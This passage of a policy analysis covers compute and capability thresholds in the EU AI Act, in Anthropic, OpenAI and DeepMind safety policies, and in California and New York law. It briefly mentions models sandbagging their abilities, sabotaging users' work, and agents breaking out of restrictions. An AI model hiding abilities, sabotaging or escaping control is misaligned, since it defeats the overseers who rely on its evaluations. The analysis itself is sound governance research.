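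The Commission has mostly prevented developers from staying under the threshold by moving compute from training into the preparation of synthetic data. If the company in the example kept only a tenth of what the parent model wrote, it would have to generate 50 trillion tokens to get 5 trillion, which would take 4 × 10^25 FLOP. All of that compute counts, including the compute used to generate the discarded tokens.

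A company that generated the 50 trillion tokens itself could apparently still remove 4 × 10^25 FLOP from its count by putting them all online. The Commission excludes the compute used to generate public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell such data from other public text, but this company could easily identify its own. Publishing would be avoidance if the company had no other reason to do it. It would also give up a commercial advantage, since competitors could train on the same data for free.

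Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model also normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For an original of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is 1.2 × 10^25. A company could therefore use slightly more than 10^25 FLOP on the modification, enough to trigger the presumption for a new model, without becoming a provider.

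The one-third rule can also leave no one responsible for a model's extra duties. Suppose the original model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and another company uses 2.5 × 10^24 more to modify it. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, above the threshold, but the addition is less than a third of the original. The first company isn't responsible for changes that others make independently, and the second isn't normally a provider. The Commission calls the one-third rule indicative and could look instead at whether the modification significantly changed the model's capabilities or risks. This lets it address blatant cases but makes the rule less predictable for other companies.

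A modifier doesn't benefit from not knowing how much compute was used to train the original model. If the original has systemic risk and the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the limit becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For the larger original above, this is much stricter than the 1.2 × 10^25 that applies when the modifier knows the figure.

The largest gap in the threshold is the computing done when a model is used. A model can often do better on hard problems if it reasons for longer or compares several attempts before answering. The Act counts computing done before deployment, including the training that teaches a model to reason this way, but not the computing that customers later pay for. *Beyond Training* says the EU threshold does not address this kind of computing. Shifting computing from training to use is mostly legitimate, since it lets customers pay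 for extra reasoning only on the questions that need it. If the resulting model is as capable as the leading ones, the Commission can respond by designating it under Article 51(1)(b).

Some simpler ways to stay under a threshold don't work. Splitting a training run into stages doesn't lower the compute count, because all the stages belong to the same lifecycle. Training with less precise numbers, which many chips process faster, doesn't lower it either, because the Commission counts all operations equally, regardless of precision. Merging several smaller models also fails, because their compute is added together.

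Models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this deadline to their whole lifecycle. A provider may therefore gain time by continuing to improve an old base model instead of training a new one from scratch.

If avoidance were common, models might cluster just below the threshold, as reported incomes can cluster just below the level at which a higher tax begins. A test would compare the number of models just under 10^25 with the number just over it. This would be hard for outsiders to do, because many developers don't publish their compute and the permitted 30% error is large enough to blur a cluster. Bertuzzi's report that tens of models were about to cross the threshold is only weak evidence against widespread clustering, because some developers could still have stopped below it.

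### Compute as a measure of ability

The strongest argument for using compute is that a regulator can learn the figure before the model exists, whereas a capability test requires a model to test. Compute also combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number, which the Commission considers reasonably simple to estimate. Unlike benchmark scores, compute doesn't vary by chance, so a developer can't submit the best of four attempts. Nor can it lower the figure by having its model underperform on purpose.

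A large training run is also hard to hide. The 65-day example uses 25 million chip-hours, which would cost $50 million at $2 each. Invoices, electricity bills and chip logs could contradict a false report. A provider has more discretion over smaller amounts of compute, for instance when it decides which runs were exploratory research. But it would have to conceal three-quarters of the computation to make a run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP look like 9 × 10^24.

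These records deter false reports only if somebody checks them. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify compute use and evaluation results. Compute is easier to verify than most test scores, but when a provider estimates its own compute, the developer is still also the evaluator.

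The main argument against a training-compute threshold is that compute tracks ability less and less well. Better methods let developers achieve the same ability with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023 could be matched with 1.25 × 10^24 in 2026. Distillation and longer reasoning further weaken the link between training compute and ability. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy and has said it may change its approach.

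A fixed threshold can then produce two kinds of error. As the most advanced models improve, more models above 10^25 fall behind them, making the presumption false for those that do. Meanwhile, models below 10^25 reach abilities that once required far more compute. Raising the threshold would reduce the first kind of error and increase the second.

Which error matters more depends on what the law is for. The Act's definition covers models that match the most advanced ones, so France and Germany have a good case for a higher threshold. But if the concern is a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, the danger doesn't shrink when other models become more capable. The compute needed to reach that level falls over time, which is an argument for keeping the threshold where it is or even lowering it.

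Specialised models are a further difficulty. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model, as posing systemic risk even though it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, but only if they are general-purpose. Its usual criterion for that includes the ability to generate language, images or video, and its guidelines treat a model that only predicts weather or physical systems as out of scope. ESM3's provider could argue that a model of proteins is similarly narrow.

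*Beyond Training* concludes that compute thresholds are a useful first screen for powerful models but can't govern what happens after training. The Act partly follows this approach, since it requires providers to evaluate models that cross 10^25 FLOP but does not ban those models. Some false triggers are acceptable in a first screen if exemptions are quick. Missed triggers are harder to correct, because the Commission must learn of the model without a notice from its provider.

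### The thresholds of 10^26

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a higher threshold in the United States. Developers had to report safety test results and other information to the government for models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same threshold for duties to assess and reduce a model's risks. California and New York also use compute to decide which developers their AI laws cover.

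The 16,000 chips in the earlier example would need about 181 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, compared with 18 for 10^25. The model that took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train would fall under the EU's rules but below the American and Korean thresholds. A higher threshold spares more developers the cost of compliance, but also lets distilled or efficiently trained models use more compute without crossing it.

The American order also had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. ESM3 was trained with 10^24 operations, ten times that threshold, so the order would probably have covered it on compute alone, without a government decision about its abilities. The Commission could try something similar, because Article 51(3) allows it to supplement its single compute threshold with benchmarks and indicators.

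## Capability thresholds in AI companies' own safety policies

Training compute can show which models deserve a closer look, but not what they can do. Several AI companies have written policies that tie safeguards to dangerous abilities instead. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 essay by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, describes the principle that if a model has a given dangerous ability, specific safeguards must be in place, and the company will delay the model if it needs time to build them.

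A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a policy or law requires more safeguards. Thresholds let a company put off expensive safeguards until a model needs them, and they let people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous agree on what to do if it does. Companies' safety policies are voluntary, although some laws now require developers to publish them.

### From test to decision

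Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (Anthropic, 2025) grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every model had to meet ASL-2. ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. One threshold for requiring ASL-3 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

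Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. A model met this standard if it did as well on relevant automated tests as Anthropic would expect from four times the training compute, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had accumulated.

A full assessment followed, ideally within about a month. Anthropic had to identify the most likely ways for someone to misuse the model, run tests that gave strong evidence that it lacked the skills required, and forecast how much its results might improve with further training. It also had to try hard to bring out the model's abilities, which researchers call *elicitation*. This included testing a version without the usual safety training, because a model that refuses a dangerous question may still be able to answer it.

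The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decided whether the model was far enough below the threshold. Before a release, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no shares in Anthropic who appoint some of its directors. Neither body had to approve the decision.

If Anthropic could not show that a model was below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it, apply ASL-3 safeguards, and check whether the model needed ASL-4. This "cannot rule out" standard accepts more false triggers to avoid missed ones.

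Version 2.2 also had a fallback in case safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those were not enough, it had to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It also had to pause the training of any equally capable model until ASL-3 security was in place.

### The ASL-3 decision for Claude Opus 4

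Anthropic applied the standard on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The model's system card, where Anthropic reports its tests of the model, describes a trial that measured how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Participants had up to two days to write a plan. One group used only the internet, and another also used Claude with its safeguards removed. Each group had eight to ten people.

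Plans written using only the internet averaged 25%, and those written with Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk, and that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable.

Opus 4 was therefore on the acceptable side, but each average had a margin of 13 percentage points. Moving both averages by that much in opposite directions gives ratios from 1.3 (50% against 38%) to 6.3 (76% against 12%). The trial was too small to distinguish an acceptable risk from a serious one. Anthropic judged 2.53 too close to the limit to rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but stressed that it had not determined that the model had done so. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, with a ratio of 1.7, stayed at ASL-2.

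If the policy had required proof that a model was dangerous, the same trial would have led to the opposite decision, since 2.53 is about half of 5.

The new safeguards included programs that screened conversations for help with weapons, and more than 100 security controls. Anthropic had prepared them in advance and activated them at launch. They cost money and probably blocked some harmless requests, but did not visibly delay the product.

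### When tests no longer rule anything out

Anthropic had a harder time with its threshold for automated research. Version 2.2 of its policy set this at the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic would first check whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Failing this check meant that a model could not replace a researcher, but passing did not prove that it could. Once models routinely passed, the check was *saturated*, meaning it could no longer rule out that a model had reached the threshold.

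By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of this ability. Anthropic wrote in the system card that its decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on supporting software. Even if 10% of all qualified staff had believed it, there was about a 19% chance that a random sample of 16 would include no one who did.

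Five of the 16 had initially given answers that suggested the opposite. When Anthropic contacted them, they said they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Checking surprising answers is sensible, but unless the other 11 employees get the same check, corrections can only move the count in the company's favour.

Anthropic acknowledged that month that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' work. The report covered much of the same material as the safety case that crossing the threshold would have required.

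METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's first risk report, also from February. METR (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cited research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It added that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, a possibility that Anthropic's argument missed.

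Outside evaluators have also run short of hard tests. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged the model unlikely to automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on trends across earlier models. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own, but an evaluator that works mostly from a company's figures can check the company's reasoning better than it can check the figures themselves.

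### What version 3 changed

Two weeks after acknowledging these difficulties, Anthropic rewrote the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow them if other developers do not. It reasoned that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

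The difference is greatest for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security for such a model, to protect it from theft by states. Version 3.0 moved a similar level of security into its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic's own plan for this threshold includes ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour, but sets no minimum level of security.

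Version 3.0 also introduced risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. They must cover all its public models and some internal ones, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then. The table includes the two revisions that preceded the ASL-3 decision.

| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Dropped the commitment to define tests for the next safety level by the time a model reached the current one |
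| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause regardless of competitors; added risk reports and a public list of safety goals |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarified that the research threshold means doubling AI progress, not doubling researchers' productivity |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Let the Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers |
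| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Narrowed the research threshold; required Anthropic to disclose its redactions |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires an external review if a risk report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the public version leaves out information needed to judge the risk. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. These terms are better than those of an October review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which Anthropic had the right to veto or redact but did not.

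The Trust can require a second opinion, but it can't normally overrule Anthropic. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a risk report. The board and the Trust have to approve it only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust.

Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. They apply when Anthropic has or is about to have a model above the research threshold. If it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. It can end the delay earlier if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model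 has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Both conditions are hard to meet. If Anthropic thought each of four competitors had an independent 80% chance of having adequate safeguards, the chance that all four did would be only 41%. Doubt about a model's abilities led to more safeguards under version 2.2, whereas under version 3.4 Anthropic is released from its promise to delay if it doubts that competitors' safeguards are adequate.

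Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and defended it in a post on the day of its release. He accepted that many people had understood the old policy as a commitment to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. But he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and he thought some of the old requirements had distorted its safety work. A company that must either meet a rigid requirement or stop has a reason to interpret its evidence generously, and may divert effort from more useful work to meet the requirement.

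Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI safety, replied that Anthropic had broken important promises that people had relied on, making it harder to trust AI companies' future commitments. He gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance. Mowshowitz has the better argument about trust, because readers could not tell from Anthropic's power to amend the policy that its central promise was temporary. Karnofsky may still be right that a pause by one company would do little to reduce the overall risk.

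Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of the risk reports in version 3, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he wrote that he had been wrong, because Anthropic was disclosing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it could have kept to itself. However, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he called the company's standards "still woefully inadequate".

### The threshold for faster AI progress

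Version 3.4 defines two ways to cross the research threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second is an observed or expected doubling of the pace of AI progress, provided that automated research is plausibly a major cause and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic defines doubling as making two years' normal progress in one. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, doubling the pace means an 81-fold increase in a year (9 × 9), not 18-fold. The baseline is hard to establish because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

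Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. SiliconANGLE noted that Anthropic was less confident than before that it was below the threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two.

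METR read the private version and calculated that one of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97. With normal progress of ninefold a year, that means a 76-fold yearly increase, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.2, there would be about a 44% chance that the true factor was above two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, but said it was plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking the models had not.

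Other readers can't easily check who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. This concern is legitimate, but it gives a company reason to withhold more of the evidence as it gets closer to this threshold.

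On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the statement in an updated prospectus for Anthropic's sale of shares, but no separate announcement on the company's website. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which gave Anthropic a reason to be candid that a voluntary policy doesn't provide.

Anthropic based the finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but the rule on external review applies to reports on *models* that cross the threshold, so Anthropic could argue that it has met the threshold without yet having a model that triggers review.

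A finding based on expectations has the advantage of coming before the danger. Test results can show that progress has doubled only after the research responsible has happened. But forecasts are harder to audit than results, and Anthropic did not state which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the state of the art before using it for research on improving later models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company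 had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

If the leading companies are about three months apart, six weeks of delay is nearly half the gap. These delays are therefore evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down to its own disadvantage. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described them as voluntary steps that the company hoped to formalise over time, so until it does, Anthropic can end them whenever it chooses.

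### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds. A model rated "High" could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model rated "Critical" could create new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place even during development. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

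In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High for biological and chemical risks. It had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the rating as a precaution. In February 2026 it took the same approach to GPT-5.3-Codex's cyberattack risk. Anthropic had taken much the same position with Opus 4, and like Anthropic, OpenAI released both products with safeguards.

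OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its requirements, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a serious risk without further safeguards. To deal with uncertainty, the company's evaluators set an alert threshold below each level. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but not the critical level. The company responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up work on safeguards.

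Suppose the critical level is a true score of 50, the test has a standard error of 3 points and the alert threshold is 44. A model at the critical level would fail to set off the alert only about 2% of the time. A model with a true score of 44 would set it off half the time, but that false alarm does little harm if it leads only to more testing. If models gain two points a month, the gap also gives the developer three months to prepare. These benefits depend on the developer acting on the alert, and on the test not saturating before models reach the critical level.

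### The company as its own examiner

In all three policies, the company that would pay for the safeguards also runs the decisive tests, interprets them and can rewrite the policy. It can get a convenient result without faking anything. In 2024 Anthropic reported that some of its early evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and counting the best one. A model that solves a task on 20% of attempts will solve it at least once in four attempts 59% of the time, so leaving out the extra attempts makes a model look safer in a test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic thought the effect on its conclusions was small, and outsiders know about the lapse only because the company disclosed it. Models may also hide their abilities, which is called sandbagging, and an honest developer could miss this.

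The timing of some revisions is also a concern. About seven weeks before releasing its first ASL-3 model, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define ASL-4 tests. Eight days before the release, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. It explained that the main danger from weapons knowledge came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the model. That explanation is reasonable, and Anthropic published the change, but a company that can narrow a requirement just before it applies has much less to fear from triggering it.

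Anthropic also narrowed the research threshold on July 8, 2026, a week before the date on which METR thought its models might already have crossed it. Under the revised definition, AI could speed up research a great deal without meeting the threshold if other factors kept overall progress from accelerating. Four months later, Anthropic declared the threshold met, so it does not seem to have made the change to avoid that finding.

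Anthropic and OpenAI have behaved better than their incentives would suggest, applying safeguards on uncertain evidence rather than waiting for proof. But for Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, the safeguards were ready and the product went on sale. Under those conditions, a false trigger does a company little harm and may improve its reputation. A trigger that stopped a company from selling its best model for months would be a far harder test. Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to hold a model back in that situation before the situation arose.

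Anthropic could reduce this problem and keep the power to revise its policy by applying any weaker rule only to models whose training begins after it publishes the change. It then could not relax a threshold for a model about to cross it.

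## Laws that attach duties to dangerous capabilities

A company that breaks a voluntary safety policy may damage its reputation, but it can't be fined unless a law backs the policy. California now requires large AI developers to publish their safety policies and can penalise a company that doesn't follow its own. A similar law takes effect in New York in January 2027. Under both laws, the developer chooses the thresholds in its policy. The EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress instead put the test of a model's abilities in the law itself.

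### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically on the safety of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up with little revenue would not have those duties, even if it had raised billions from investors and built a highly capable model.

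The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies and its use of outside evaluators. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain behaviour by the model, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. These definitions establish which dangers a company must cover but don't specify the test score at which it should be concerned.

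When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It breaks the law if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident, misleads the public about its compliance or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty, of at most $1 million per violation. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million in late changes to the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. They also exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

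The late changes also narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm. For example, a developer that loses control of a model has to report it as a loss of control only if somebody is killed or injured. But control can fail without anyone getting hurt. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that when OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their restrictions in 2026, the incident fell outside the law's disclosure rules, though OpenAI made it public anyway.

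### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect a year after California's law. An amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
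| Compute threshold for a frontier model | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue of a large developer | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* adds that the Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. This limit hardly narrows the Act's coverage, since almost any popular chatbot operates there.

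New York nearly required large AI developers to undergo an annual independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed the audit among their duties, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version leaves it out. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the state will instead have a new office in its Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules. If that power extends to the content of safety policies, the office could require developers to state their thresholds more precisely.

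No federal statute had displaced either law by mid-2026. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. In June, Rep. Obernolte's office (2026) circulated a discussion draft of a federal AI law, which has no legal force unless Congress enacts it. In August, OpenAI was asking California to make SB 53 stricter.

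### Why a vague policy is safer for the company

A law that penalises companies for breaking their own policies gives them a reason to promise less, because a more informative policy carries more legal risk. Suppose one company's policy requires extra safeguards when a model solves at least half of 40 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each, and another's requires "appropriate" safeguards when its experts find a "significant" risk. If both models solve 25 tasks and neither company adds safeguards, the first company has clearly broken its policy. The second has broken its policy only if somebody can show that its experts did not believe what they wrote or never considered the question.

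Companies also have some reasons to set specific thresholds. SB 53 requires a description of thresholds, so a framework that contains only general principles might violate the law. Customers and investors may also prefer a company whose promises they can check. But a company can satisfy the law with thresholds that depend on its own judgement, and legislators would struggle to forbid this because experts often disagree about which test results indicate danger.

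A company can also change its policy before a release. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, so the public may learn of a weaker threshold only after the model is on sale. The rule still improves on a purely voluntary policy, because a company can't quietly ignore a threshold and must publicly justify dropping it.

Breaking the law may cost a company less than complying, even when the breach is clear. If building the missing safeguards would delay a model by a month and cost $20 million in sales, a $1 million penalty would not deter the company, even if it knew it would be caught. The attorney general would have to prove 20 separate violations for the penalties to match the $20 million saved. Bad publicity could cost the company more than the fine, but companies already faced that risk before the law existed.

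### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as "High" in cybersecurity, which it had not done for any earlier model.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the new law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

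Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had also taken precautions by withholding full API access, which would have let customers automate the model on a large scale, and by reserving the riskiest uses for vetted security professionals. But these measures mainly protect against people who misuse the model, whereas the Midas Project's complaint was about a model that misbehaves on its own.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified the rule in the safety report published with the model. Under that clarification, the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including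 its Safety Advisory Group, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, thought the framework was unambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also doubted the finding on autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

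OpenAI's marketing gave the critics some support. On the day of the release, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) described a shift to models that can "work autonomously for hours or even days". OpenAI could answer that finishing a long programming task is different from running a cyberattack without supervision. Without an agreed test of long-range autonomy, nobody can settle which one the condition refers to.

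The company also used different standards of proof for the two abilities. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of ability. It had no definitive test to rule out a high level of autonomy either, so if it had applied the same standard there, it would have had to add the disputed safeguards.

The critics have the stronger case on procedure, because OpenAI wrote the framework in April 2025, before SB 53 became law, and had months to clarify it before it became legally binding. It is harder to judge whether the company broke the law, because a court would have to decide how much weight to give a company's later explanation of its own words. In contract disputes, judges often interpret an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. A similar rule in SB 53 would remove much of the advantage of vague drafting.

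Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. Nolan reports that the attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation. No official finding has become public.

The Midas Project could make its accusation because the framework and the safety report were both public. A similar lapse would be much harder for outsiders to spot with a model that a company uses only internally. Under SB 53, developers send summaries of their risk assessments for such models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

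### How the EU tests capabilities

The AI Act lets the European Commission decide which models are dangerous, rather than leaving that to their developers. The Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities or impact as well as its training compute. It can do so on its own initiative or after a scientific panel of independent experts issues a warning, called a qualified alert. The Commission can therefore learn from the panel about a powerful model whose provider had no duty to notify anyone.

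Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria the Commission must consider. Apart from compute, they include the model's size and training data, the kinds of input and output it handles, its benchmark results, how autonomous it is, and how easily it learns new tasks. Few of the criteria have a numerical threshold, but the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU's market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

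This approach is hard to game because it sets no threshold for a provider to stay just below, but that also makes the Commission's decisions hard to predict. A provider whose model scores well on some benchmarks and badly on others can't be sure whether the Commission will designate the model, and another provider with similar results could reasonably complain if its model were treated differently.

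After designation, the provider has to evaluate the model. The EU's Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how signatories should do this. They must examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Their evaluations must be rigorous enough for others to reproduce. Evaluators must also guard against sandbagging and try to bring out the model's full abilities, using at least the skill and resources of the people likely to misuse it. A company that gave a model one attempt at each task, when an attacker could easily make a hundred, would not meet this standard.

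The Code also requires independent external evaluators to test the model, with two exceptions. A signatory can skip them if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment. Both exceptions are sensible, because qualified evaluators are scarce and repeating every test on a minor update would waste their time. But the signatory compares the two models itself, and it also sets the pay and working conditions that may put evaluators off.

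The Code is closer to SB 53 in how it handles the results. Signatories define their own risk tiers, based on measurable capabilities, and decide which tier is acceptable. A company can therefore still benefit from setting a convenient threshold, although the Commission reviews the company's framework and can question it. Meta refused to sign the Code but must meet the same legal duties another way.

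### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

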